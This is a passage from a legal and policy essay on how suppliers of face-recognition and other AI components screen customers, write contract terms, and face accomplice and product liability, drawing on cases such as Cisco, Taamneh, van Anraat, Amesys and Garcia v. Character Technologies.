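| Programme | Hours | True cases found | Innocent customers still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen only | 500 | 8 | 100 |
| First screen, then second check of flagged customers | 1,575 | 7 | 10 |
| Stricter first screen that catches 9 and flags 20% of the rest, then second check | 4,570 | 8 | 40 |
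| Second check of all customers | 20,000 | 9 | 199 |

With the stricter screen, the supplier works about 3,000 more hours to find one more case. Checking everyone thoroughly takes about another 15,000 hours and finds one more. These figures are optimistic because they assume the second check works equally well on every customer, but the misusers that pass the first screen are probably the best at hiding their plans. The numbers are invented, but any supplier with few misusers among many customers faces the same kind of trade-off.

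In the two-stage programme, three of the ten misusers still get the component because the first screen misses two and the specialist wrongly clears one. A missed case is therefore weak evidence of negligence, even if the warning signs look obvious after a scandal. An accuser should have to identify a check that a careful supplier would have made and that would probably have caught the customer. The OECD similarly describes due diligence as a standard of improvement, not perfection.

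The accuser's case is much stronger if the first screen flagged the customer and nobody followed up. A 7% chance of misuse is too low to show willful blindness, but ten hours of follow-up is little work when the harm could be ethnic profiling. If the chance of misuse is 41% after the second check and the supplier sells anyway, with no further safeguards, the supplier may well be reckless.

How much checking is reasonable also depends on the component. The supplier of a general face model can hardly spend the 20,000 hours it would take to investigate every customer. But a company that offers 20 buyers a tool for detecting members of one ethnic minority could investigate them all in 200 hours, so it would have little excuse for relying on a 15-minute screen.

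Even 1,575 hours may be too much for a small company. The US State Department says a supplier's responsibility to respect human rights does not depend on its size (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles*, 2020). The OECD accepts that diligence should be proportionate to a company's size and the severity of the harm, and encourages small firms to pool resources. A small supplier could also stop selling to police forces, or to integrators that serve them, if it lacks the resources to investigate them.

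Someone who earns nothing from the sale should decide the serious cases. Under the State Department's guidance, a red flag does not automatically end a sale, so the reviewer can approve it, refuse it, or offer a restricted version or a hosted service. The process has failed if the reviewer approves every case, or if sales staff deliver the product before the reviewer has decided.

### Writing the terms

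Contract terms are especially useful when screening leaves some doubt. The State Department recommends terms that address the specific risks of the product. A ban on sorting people by ethnicity applies even where local law permits ethnic profiling and a ban on "unlawful use" would not prevent it.

| Clause | What speaks for it | How it can fail | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on named uses | Gives the supplier a clear ground for ending the contract | The customer ignores it | Outsiders report a banned use |
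| Duty to put the same terms in resale contracts | Covers buyers whom the supplier never meets | The integrator leaves the terms out | The integrator can't produce its contracts |
| Right to audit | Lets the supplier check logs, gallery sizes and thresholds | A police customer refuses on security grounds | The customer keeps postponing the audit |
| Licence key that expires | Lets the supplier end use without going to court | The customer bypasses the key | Evidence of use appears after the key expires |
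| Right to withdraw updates and support | Works even when the customer runs the software itself | The old version is good enough | The customer keeps using the product after the withdrawal |

The State Department advises suppliers to reserve the right to end access if they find evidence of misuse "in [their] sole discretion". Without that right, a customer could keep using the component while disputing whether it had broken the contract. Customers can reasonably object that a mistaken cut-off could shut down a border gate or interrupt a search for missing people. As a compromise, the contract could let the supplier suspend the service immediately and require an independent expert to review the decision within a fixed time.

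An audit right can also weaken the supplier's legal position. A supplier that could have inspected a customer's logs but never did will find it harder to defend its ignorance than one that had no access. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the clause out. A supplier can limit the risk by stating in the contract when it will audit, for example after any credible complaint. In the EU, it could put these terms in the same contract as the written agreement under Article 25(4) of the AI Act.

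There is little evidence on whether users obey the restrictions in AI licences, and nobody appears to have measured how often they break them. Many users may never see the restrictions, since Jewitt and colleagues found that developers rarely keep licences written for AI models when they build a model into an application. The OECD says that a licence owner can enforce terms for more restricted systems, but that this is potentially difficult for fully downloadable or open ones. The clearest example of enforcement is from 2025, when Microsoft cut off an Israeli military customer. Microsoft could do this without going to court because it hosted the services.

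### Watching use and acting on reports

A supplier of a hosted service can monitor its use for unexpected changes, such as when a customer with a phone-lock product starts searching large galleries. The OECD also suggests limiting how often customers can use a system and restricting some features. But suppliers may not be able to tell the purpose of a search from request volumes alone, and they see much less of how customers use software that runs on the customers' own servers.

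Regular reviews can make up for some of this. The State Department recommends reassessing a customer before renewing a licence or providing a new service, and after major political changes in the customer's country. An annual review is easy to schedule but could come ten months after a coup. A review triggered by news is faster but requires someone to follow the news. Monitoring has failed if journalists keep finding misuse before the supplier does.

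Suppliers also need a way for outsiders to report misuse, because the people a system harms are rarely its customers. The State Department recommends that suppliers set up secure channels that accept anonymous reports and investigate every complaint. If a complaint is credible and significant, the supplier should disable the product remotely or limit updates and support until the investigation ends.

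This advice is stricter than the OECD's general approach, which treats ending a business relationship as a last resort and often favors staying if the customer has a realistic prospect of improving. The two are compatible if the supplier suspends service first and decides later whether to end the contract. A supplier that leaves immediately loses its influence over the customer, but one that stays may keep contributing to the abuse while it waits for reforms that never come. To avoid waiting indefinitely, the supplier can set a deadline for specific changes, such as deleting a watchlist of protesters.

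A supplier that contributed to the harm should also help to remedy it. If police detained someone because of ethnic profiling, the remedy could be compensation, an apology and help with correcting police records. A supplier's complaints process is probably not working if it closes every case as unproven or takes months to answer the first message.

### Keeping records

The OECD recommends that companies document risks and the decisions they make about them. For each sale, the supplier of the face-embedding kit could record the component's rating, the searches it made, the buyer's answers, any doubts and the reasons for its decision. It should keep records of searches that found nothing, since they may be its best evidence of diligence if someone later accuses it of ignoring a customer's history.

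Detailed records can also prove that a supplier knew about a risk and sold anyway, so some companies may prefer to write down as little as possible. That is a poor strategy for a careful supplier, because without records it can't tell whether it made an honest mistake or never did the check. Records are unreliable if staff write them after a complaint arrives or copy the same reasons into every file. Checking dates and comparing files will usually reveal either problem.

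The State Department also recommends that suppliers report publicly, at least once a year, on their due diligence and on any credible complaints and how they resolved them. Outsiders can then compare a supplier's claims with what they know of its customers, though confidentiality may prevent the supplier from naming those customers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) warns investors that surveillance companies often lack meaningful human rights safeguards or oversight.

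### Models that anyone can download

A developer who publishes a model loses most of these options. The table compares a model that anyone may copy and repost with one whose weights people can download after registering and accepting terms.

| Step | Weights behind a registration form | Open publication |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the component | Possible before release | Possible before release |
| Screen the buyer and resellers | Possible only for people who register | Impossible |
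| Ask about end use | Possible, but answers are hard to check | Impossible |
| Resolve doubts before supply | Possible by refusing a download | Impossible for individual users |
| Write terms | Possible, but hard to enforce | Possible only if the licence is not fully open |
| Watch use | Public traces only | Public traces only |
| Act on reports | Can refuse future downloads but not disable copies | Can remove the original and warn users, but not disable copies |
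| Keep records | Possible, including who registered | Possible for the decision to publish |

Screening everyone who registers soon becomes impractical as their number grows. If 100,000 people download a face model and the first screen flags 5% of them, a second check of those 5,000 people at ten hours each would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 employees working for a year. Anyone the developer refused could still get a copy from someone else.

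The decision to publish is therefore the developer's main safeguard, and the developer can't reverse it once other people have copies. The OECD suggests releasing a system gradually as evidence about its risks emerges. A developer could first offer a face model as a hosted service, spend a year studying how customers use it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. This would delay harmless projects too, and some researchers may need the weights to test the model for bias. But the developer would learn how some customers use the model while it could still stop them.

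## When the supplier is accused of helping someone else do wrong

A supplier that learns of misuse and keeps supplying the customer may be accused of helping the customer do wrong. Lawyers call this accomplice liability, or aiding and abetting. The accuser must show that someone else committed a wrong and that the accused assisted it with a certain state of mind, usually knowledge or purpose. If police use a system built on the face-embedding kit to find members of a minority and then torture them, the torture is the wrong and supplying the kit is the assistance. A supplier that was only careless in checking its customer is not an accomplice, although it may face a claim about its own product or conduct.

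Victims can sue the supplier for damages, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Since 2023, the US Supreme Court has made the civil suits much harder to win. Criminal courts in Europe have punished suppliers who knew what their customers would do.

### The allegations against Cisco

In 2011, 13 Chinese nationals and one American sued the American network equipment maker Cisco, its chief executive, John Chambers, and another executive, Fredy Cheung. The plaintiffs practiced Falun Gong, a religious movement that China outlawed in 1999. They accused Cisco of helping the Chinese authorities find people whom officials then detained and tortured. No court has tested the evidence. The courts assumed the allegations were true because they were deciding only whether the suit could go ahead.

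The Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023) summarises the complaint, which alleges that the Communist Party and the police wanted a system, the Golden Shield, to identify Falun Gong practitioners from their internet use, but that China lacked the technology to build it. Chambers allegedly met China's president several times, starting as early as 1998, to discuss what Cisco could offer. At trade shows in Beijing, Cisco's brochures allegedly promoted its services as useful for the *douzheng* of Falun Gong, which the plaintiffs describe as the Party's term for campaigns of persecution and torture. According to the complaint, the police chose Cisco in 2001 to submit the high-level design of a national network.

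Cisco allegedly developed several features specifically to find Falun Gong practitioners. One was a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity typical of practitioners, which the system used to identify individual users. In effect, this was a classifier for members of one religion. Cisco allegedly added signatures in regular software updates, trained security officers to use the system and connected it to national databases on practitioners' families, contacts and past interrogations. Nearly all the plaintiffs allege that officials used information from the system while torturing them.

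According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's account of the complaint in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), Cisco also allegedly helped build a nationwide video network. Combined with face recognition, the network allegedly became a primary means of identifying practitioners at protests and religious gatherings.

### The Ninth Circuit's test

The trial judge dismissed the suit in 2014. In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to revive the claims against Cisco under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' suits for wrongs that violate international law. All three judges voted to revive the American plaintiff's claim against the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" them to torture.

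The Ninth Circuit drew its definition of assistance from the decisions of international criminal tribunals, which require help that has a substantial effect on the crime. Cisco argued that the help must also be "specifically directed" at the crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had adopted that requirement in a 2013 judgment but rejected it the next year, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it too.

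Cisco also argued that its tools had lawful uses. In response, the Ninth Circuit cited the case of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, whose help to armed groups in Sierra Leone included satellite phones. A harmless item can assist a crime, so the test is the effect it had. In a precedent closer to face recognition, the tribunal for Rwanda convicted a military chaplain who had pointed out Tutsi refugees to soldiers, who then took them away and killed them. The Ninth Circuit found it unimportant that Cisco had supplied a tool rather than pointed anyone out, because the technology was allegedly essential to finding the victims.

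The judges gave weight to the fact that China could not build such a system itself at the time. That reasoning could help the supplier of an ordinary face-embedding kit. If the police could have downloaded an equally good model for free, the supplier can argue that its kit made little difference to what they did.

The Ninth Circuit required the accused to have acted with knowledge, which it defined to include awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that their acts would assist a crime. They need not have known exactly which crime. The most damaging evidence, if genuine, came from inside Cisco: a presentation that listed *douzheng* among the project's key purposes, an engineer who called it a major purpose of the software, and files that mentioned detention centres and labour camps. The plaintiffs also cited shareholder resolutions from seven different years, updates from consultants, and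 years of press and government reports on the torture.

The internal files suggest that Cisco knew what its system was for, whereas press reports show only that the abuses were widely known. The Ninth Circuit said that courts may attribute knowledge to a defendant when abuses are common knowledge, which brings its test close to a "reason to know" standard. The evidence against a supplier of a general component could consist of little more than such reports.

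The judges added in a footnote that the allegations would probably also meet a test of purpose, because Cisco had allegedly tailored its software and training to the authorities' unlawful goals in order to win the contracts. Whether the law requires knowledge or purpose therefore matters less for a supplier that customises its product for an abuse than for one that sells a standard product to a customer it knows to be abusive.

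Cisco also argued that it was entitled to rely on American export rules, which did not restrict sales of networking equipment to the Chinese police. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because rules that don't regulate a sale can't protect the seller from other laws. By the same reasoning, a supplier whose face model needs no export licence could still be an accomplice.

### How the Supreme Court ended the suit

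The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit on June 23, 2026, holding by six votes to three that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international norms. *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) had left room for a few. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, reasoned that such suits almost always affect foreign policy and that the power to create rights to sue belongs to Congress. If victims have no right to sue over a violation, they can't sue anyone for aiding it.

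The majority did not change the law on three wrongs that were familiar when Congress passed the statute: piracy, violation of safe conducts and offences against ambassadors. None of them is likely to help a victim of surveillance. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) concludes that the decision effectively overruled *Sosa*.

Eight justices agreed that the Torture Victim Protection Act doesn't cover aiding and abetting. Barrett pointed out that the Act never mentions aiding and abetting, and that to "subject" someone to torture means to cause them to undergo it. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan accepted that result but said Congress doesn't have to use particular words to create accomplice liability.

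Sotomayor alone disagreed, arguing that a company that equips a torture chamber subjects people to torture. She also noted that both sides agreed the Act covers commanders who should have known their subordinates were torturing people and failed to prevent it. On the majority's reading, a commander who took no part in the torture but should have known about it may therefore owe damages, while an executive who knowingly supplied the tools does not.

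Kagan and Jackson joined all of Sotomayor's dissent that dealt with the Alien Tort Statute. Sotomayor wrote that the US government had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong for years, so a suit against an American company would hardly change relations with China. She also cited a study that found only 300 suits under the statute up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded. These are good answers to the fear of diplomatic trouble and a flood of litigation, but not to the majority's other argument, that only Congress can create a right to sue. That argument would apply even if every such suit were harmless.

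In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court took away the victims' route to an American court without clearing Cisco. It did not decide what Cisco knew, whether the company assisted torture, or whether an accomplice must act with purpose. Cisco had asked the Court to consider the question of purpose, but the order granting review left it out. Before the justices, Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises aiding and abetting. Congress could restore the victims' route to court by passing a law.

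Other defendants soon tried to use the ruling. In July 2026 the military contractor CACI (2026) asked a federal appeals court to throw out a judgment holding it liable for its employees' part in an alleged conspiracy with soldiers who tortured detainees in Iraq. CACI argued that, under *Cisco*, the trial court never had jurisdiction.

### Three rulings on knowing supply

Even where a statute lets victims sue an accomplice, knowing about the wrongdoing may not be enough to make a supplier liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They sued under an American law that makes anyone who aids terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance" liable to American victims. The family argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and did too little to stop it.

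The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies in May 2023. It held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing, as Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) reports. The defendant must also have helped with the particular wrong, here the nightclub attack. General help to the wrongdoer's organisation is not enough, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. The more remote the defendant's connection to the wrong, the more intentional the help must have been, according to the opinion as quoted by Courthouse News.

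The family had also pointed to the companies' recommendation algorithms, which match posts and videos to users. The Court rejected this argument because the algorithms treated the group's material like any other. A face-embedding kit likewise compares all faces in the same way, so its supplier could rely heavily on *Taamneh*. The supplier could not do so if it retrained the kit to find members of one minority, because the kit would no longer treat all faces alike.

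Under *Taamneh*, a supplier may also be liable if it provides an ordinary product in an unusual way. The Court's example was *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could use. A face recognition supplier might be in a similar position if it offered a maker of phone locks discounts on licences to search ten million faces and asked no questions.

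In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal law bars most suits over the criminal use of guns, but it makes an exception when a manufacturer has knowingly broken the law on gun sales. That can include aiding a dealer's illegal sales. Mexico alleged that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit. Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent retailer "whom it fails to make follow the law" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

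Mexico's complaint was also too general. According to Amy Howe, who reports on the Court for SCOTUSblog, Jackson wrote separately that the complaint did not identify the dealers who had supposedly broken the law. A component supplier with careless resellers is in much the same position as the gun makers. Its position would be much worse if it had helped a named reseller disguise a sale to an abusive police force.

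The most recent of these rulings, *Cox v. Sony*, is from March 2026. Sony and other music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against the internet provider Cox because it kept serving customers it knew were sharing music illegally. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount, but the Supreme Court then held that Cox was not liable at all. Seven justices joined the majority opinion. It seems to reject a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026). Under that test, a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have kept a narrow version of the test.

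The majority requires an accuser to prove intent. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the accuser can do this by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, or that it offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, and it had responded to complaints with warnings, suspensions and some terminations.

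None of the three rulings governs suits over repression abroad. The table shows how each might apply if Congress gave victims a right to sue and courts borrowed that ruling's reasoning. In both columns, the supplier knows the police unit will use the system to find and torture members of a minority.

| Ruling | What it requires beyond knowledge | Standard face-embedding kit | Kit retrained to find the minority |
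|---|---|---|---|
| *Taamneh* | Conscious and culpable participation in the particular wrong | Probably not liable | Probably liable, especially if the supplier keeps tuning it for the unit |
| *Smith & Wesson* | Active help to identified wrongdoers, not just a failure to control them | Probably not liable | Probably liable if the accuser can identify the unit and its crimes |
| *Cox* | Encouragement of the wrong, or a product tailored to it | Not liable unless the supplier encouraged the misuse | Liable if the supplier promoted that use or the kit has no substantial lawful one |

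"Tailored" has a narrower meaning in *Cox* than in the Ninth Circuit's decision. The Golden Shield also served ordinary police work, so Cisco could have argued that the system had substantial lawful uses, however carefully the company had adapted it for finding Falun Gong practitioners. Under *Cox*, the brochures would probably have been the plaintiffs' best evidence. Courts have long given weight to this kind of advertising. Ochoa describes a 1911 case in which the Supreme Court held the maker of an unauthorised *Ben Hur* film liable for theatres' showings, partly because the maker had invited those showings in its advertisements.

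The patent rule on component suppliers, which the Supreme Court drew on in the case of the copied deep fryer, sets conditions on both the supplier's knowledge and the part itself. The part must be specially made or adapted for infringement and have no substantial lawful use. A human rights law on the same model would cover the retrained kit but not the standard one.

### Poison gas and criminal liability

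Criminal courts have convicted suppliers on proof that they knew their product was being used for crime, even when it also had ordinary uses. The best-known case concerns Zyklon B, a delousing pesticide that the SS used for mass murder at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, the owner of a firm that distributed it, along with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The prosecution had to prove that the firm had supplied the gas, that the SS had used it to kill Allied nationals and that the accused knew it was meant for killing people, but not that they wanted anyone to die.

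The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who were hanged, and acquitted Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had said that Drosihn's knowledge could not make him guilty if he had no power to influence or prevent the supply. By that reasoning, an engineer who realises that a police unit is misusing a face model is in a different position from the manager who approves the sale.

An American tribunal at Nuremberg reached the opposite result in a case over the same gas. It acquitted executives of the chemical company IG Farben on this charge because the evidence did not show that they knew how the SS was using the gas, as the Ninth Circuit notes.

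The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical is used in the textile industry but is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranians and its own Kurdish population. A court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005 and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but cut the sentence by six months because the case had lasted too long.

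Van Anraat had sold the chemical for money. The appeal court found that he knew it would go into poison gas and that the Iraqi government would use the gas. Dutch law would have allowed a conviction on less knowledge, since it treats a person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result as intending it. But the courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of an intent to destroy the Kurds as a group. A supplier can therefore know enough to be an accomplice to one of a customer's crimes but not to another, even if the customer uses the same product for both.

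### Amesys and Qosmos

Prosecutors in France have applied similar law to surveillance software. French law punishes anyone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit a crime. In 2021, in a case about payments by the cement company Lafarge to armed groups in Syria, France's highest criminal court held that someone who helps the perpetrators of crimes against humanity is an accomplice if they know that the perpetrators are committing or will commit such crimes and that the help makes this easier. This applies even if the accomplice does not share the perpetrators' aims and has a commercial motive.

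The French company Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system called Eagle, which could monitor internet traffic across the country. Journalists found traces of it in a monitoring centre in Tripoli in 2011, after the government fell. Two human rights groups, FIDH and LDH, filed a criminal complaint that year, and Libyans later testified that officials had tortured them after intercepting their messages. In June 2021 investigating judges charged Amesys and several executives with complicity in torture. The Paris appeal court upheld charges against the company and its executives in November 2022. The case had not come to trial by the end of 2024.

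Qosmos supplied only one component, software that sorted internet traffic by type, such as email or web browsing. The software was a classifier, as a face-matching model is. The German company Utimaco was to build it into its own equipment, and the Italian company Area was to install the finished system for Syria's state telephone company. Journalists revealed the project in 2011, while the Syrian government was suppressing protests. Qosmos said that it then withdrew and that the system never became operational.

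FIDH and LDH filed a complaint against Qosmos in 2012, and a judicial investigation opened in 2014. The judges made the company an "assisted witness", a status short of a formal charge, and closed the case without a trial around the end of 2020. For the accusers, it was as hard to prove that Qosmos had assisted in torture as to prove what it had known. If the system never worked, no one could have used the component to find someone the police then tortured, whatever Qosmos had known about the Syrian government.

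Component suppliers will often have this defence in some form. Amesys delivered a complete system, so investigators could look for its output in prisoners' interrogations. A component may leave no such trace, and the accuser has to prove that the integrator used it, that the finished system worked and that the system contributed to the crime.

### Purpose or knowledge

International criminal law has no single rule on the accomplice's state of mind. The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone required accomplices to know that they were assisting a crime, as most courts did after the Second World War. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Two American appeals courts adopted the purpose test for suits under the Alien Tort Statute, while the Eleventh Circuit and later the Ninth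 Circuit required only knowledge.

The main argument for requiring purpose is that every source of international law accepts it, so a court that requires it can't be accused of inventing a crime. A purpose test also protects companies that sell ordinary goods in countries with abusive governments. The Ninth Circuit answered that the Rome Statute was a political compromise and by its own terms doesn't affect international law outside the treaty. The stronger objection for suppliers is that a strict purpose test would excuse almost every supplier that acts for profit, including Tesch and van Anraat, because hardly any company wants its customers to torture people.

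Much depends on what "purpose" means. David Scheffer, who led the American negotiators of the Rome Statute, reads it in light of the treaty's definition of intent, which includes awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". On that reading, having a purpose is close to being practically certain of the result. A separate provision of the treaty, on crimes by groups, covers a person who intentionally contributes to a crime while knowing that the group intends to commit it. A prosecutor might use it against an executive who sold to a police unit solely for money. The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so it could not try the company itself.

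All these tests require an international crime, such as torture or a crime against humanity. An employer that rejects applicants because of an emotion classifier commits no such crime, and ethnic profiling by police qualifies only if it is part of something more serious. Suppose, then, that the unit buying the face-embedding kit may torture the people it finds, and that the kit would substantially help it do so.

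| The manager's state of mind | Strict purpose | Scheffer's reading of purpose | Knowledge, as the Ninth Circuit defined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the unit to find and torture people | Met | Met | Met if torture is substantially likely |
| Wants only the licence fee; puts the chance of torture at 95% | Not met | Arguable | Met |
| Wants only the licence fee; puts the chance at 55% | Not met | Not met | Probably met |
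| Honestly puts the chance at 5%, although the unit's record is notorious | Not met | Not met | Arguable |

The last entry is arguable only because the Ninth Circuit would let courts infer knowledge from widely known abuses. A manager who could show that he honestly believed otherwise should escape criminal conviction, because prosecutors must prove what he actually knew.

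## When the supplier is sued for its own product or role

Victims who can't prove that a supplier was an accomplice may still have a civil claim against it. They can argue that its component was defective, that it had reason to distrust its customer, or that it did part of the customer's job and must follow the rules for that job. None of these claims requires proof that the supplier knew of a particular misuse, but most cover only some kinds of harm.

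### The component-parts rule

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, and many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under section 5, a component supplier can be liable for harm from a finished product in two situations. The first is when the component is defective and the defect causes the harm. The second is when the supplier "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

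A product is defective if it departs from its intended design, if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, or if it lacks reasonable warnings about such risks. Suppose the face-embedding kit produces ten times as many false matches for one ethnic group as for others, and training on a broader set of photographs would have closed most of the gap. The kit then arguably has a design defect, even if the supplier never measured the gap. If the kit works normally but an integrator sets a very low match threshold for searching crowds, the defect is in the finished system. The supplier is liable for that defect only if it substantially participated in designing that system.

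The Restatement sets this limit because suppliers would otherwise need enough expertise to review the decisions of the company already responsible for the finished product. Building a part to the buyer's specification, or giving technical advice about it, does not by itself count as substantial participation. The concern about expertise fits a maker of bolts better than a maker of classifiers, who often understands error rates and thresholds much better than a small integrator does. The rule also gives cautious suppliers a reason to stay out of their customers' design decisions, even when their help might prevent misuse.

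Section 5 covers harm to people or property, which usually means physical injury or damaged belongings, so it excludes much of the harm from face recognition. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a face search using software that the integrator DataWorks Plus had built with algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. Williams sued the city, which settled for $300,000 in 2024, but he did not sue any of the three companies. Being wrongly jailed overnight gives someone a strong constitutional claim against the police but only a weak product claim against the suppliers.

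### Google as an alleged component maker

The best-known attempt to apply section 5 to an AI supplier involved a generative model. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's developer, Character Technologies; the company's two founders, who had worked at Google; and Google. Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

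In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the product claims against Google. The order assumes that Garcia's allegations are true. She alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the underlying model was first built at Google. Google would not have been a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

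On substantial participation, the court relied on the cloud services and specialised processors that Google provided. Garcia alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without them. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, which was not enough to count as substantial participation. The alleged defect was that the model imitated a human, which led the boy to read too much into its replies. The court also let an aiding-and-abetting claim proceed, although it requires actual knowledge.

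The reasoning about cloud services is open to question. A company that rents out processors does not usually help design what its customers run on them, and a broad reading would make it a participant in thousands of products. But the argument could matter to a supplier that hosts a face-matching model for an integrator and adapts the service to the integrator's system. Under *Garcia*, that supplier would be more exposed than one that sells a standard kit and has no further contact with the customer, even though the host is better placed to notice misuse and stop it.

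Character Technologies also argued that software is not a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The court let the claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Suppliers of classifiers would find it harder to rely on that distinction, because a similarity score such as 0.44 expresses almost no ideas.

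In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google had supplied a component or whether the app was defective. The earlier ruling shows what a victim has to allege to get past the first stage of a lawsuit, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

### Negligent entrustment

A supplier can be liable for negligent entrustment even if its component is sound. Under Section 390 of the earlier *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), someone who supplies an item to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously may have to pay for the resulting physical harm. The textbook example is lending a car to a drunk driver.

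Many states apply the rule of negligent entrustment to sellers as well as lenders. In 2012 Janet Delana phoned a Missouri gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her daughter, who had a severe mental illness. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a pistol, and she killed her father with it. The Missouri Supreme Court allowed Delana's claim to proceed in 2016, and the shop settled for $2.2 million. For a supplier of the face-embedding kit, the human rights group's email about the police contract would be the equivalent of Delana's call. Under the reason-to-know standard, the supplier would have a weak defence if it argued that it never opened the email.

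A negligent entrustment claim works best when the supplier deals directly with the person who does the harm. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, victims' families sued the companies that made and sold the rifle. Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected their negligent entrustment claim in 2019 because the companies had no reason to think that their direct buyers would use the rifle dangerously. (It allowed a separate claim about how the rifle was advertised.) An integrator that only writes software is likewise a safe buyer, whatever its police customers do, so a supplier that sells to one has a defence that a supplier selling directly to an abusive police unit lacks.

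Section 390 applies to a "chattel", a movable object, so a court would first have to accept that licensed software counts as one. If the victims are abroad, an American court might apply foreign law or decline to hear the case. The harm must also be physical, which includes torture but not a lost job or an unlawful search.

### The EU's new product liability rules

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. Each member state has to pass laws applying it to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove fault.

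The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Its recitals exclude mere information, such as source code, and a supplier that sells only a file of weights might argue that this exclusion covers its product. The argument looks weak, because the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items. Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its own product, the company is liable for the defects the software causes, rather than the original developer.

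A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after it is sold. Foreseeability is an objective test here, as it is in the AI Act.

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective and was integrated with the product maker's authorisation. The victim can claim the full amount from either company. The component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's maker. If a security company builds the kit into a door that locks people in whenever the camera fails, the supplier can blame the door's design. It could not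 use that defence if the kit itself crashed whenever two faces appeared at once.

Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier does not comply, the court must presume that the product is defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, which could include requirements in the AI Act. The supplier can try to rebut either presumption.

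The directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data. According to the recitals, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability. The table applies these limits to a face or emotion classifier used in the EU.

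| What happens | Damage that counts? | Main obstacle to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A guard breaks a shopper's arm after a false match | Yes | The supplier may blame the guard |
| A falsely accused shopper develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder | Yes | She must link the disorder to a defect |
| Police hold a man overnight after a false match but do not injure him | No | Loss of liberty is not on the list |
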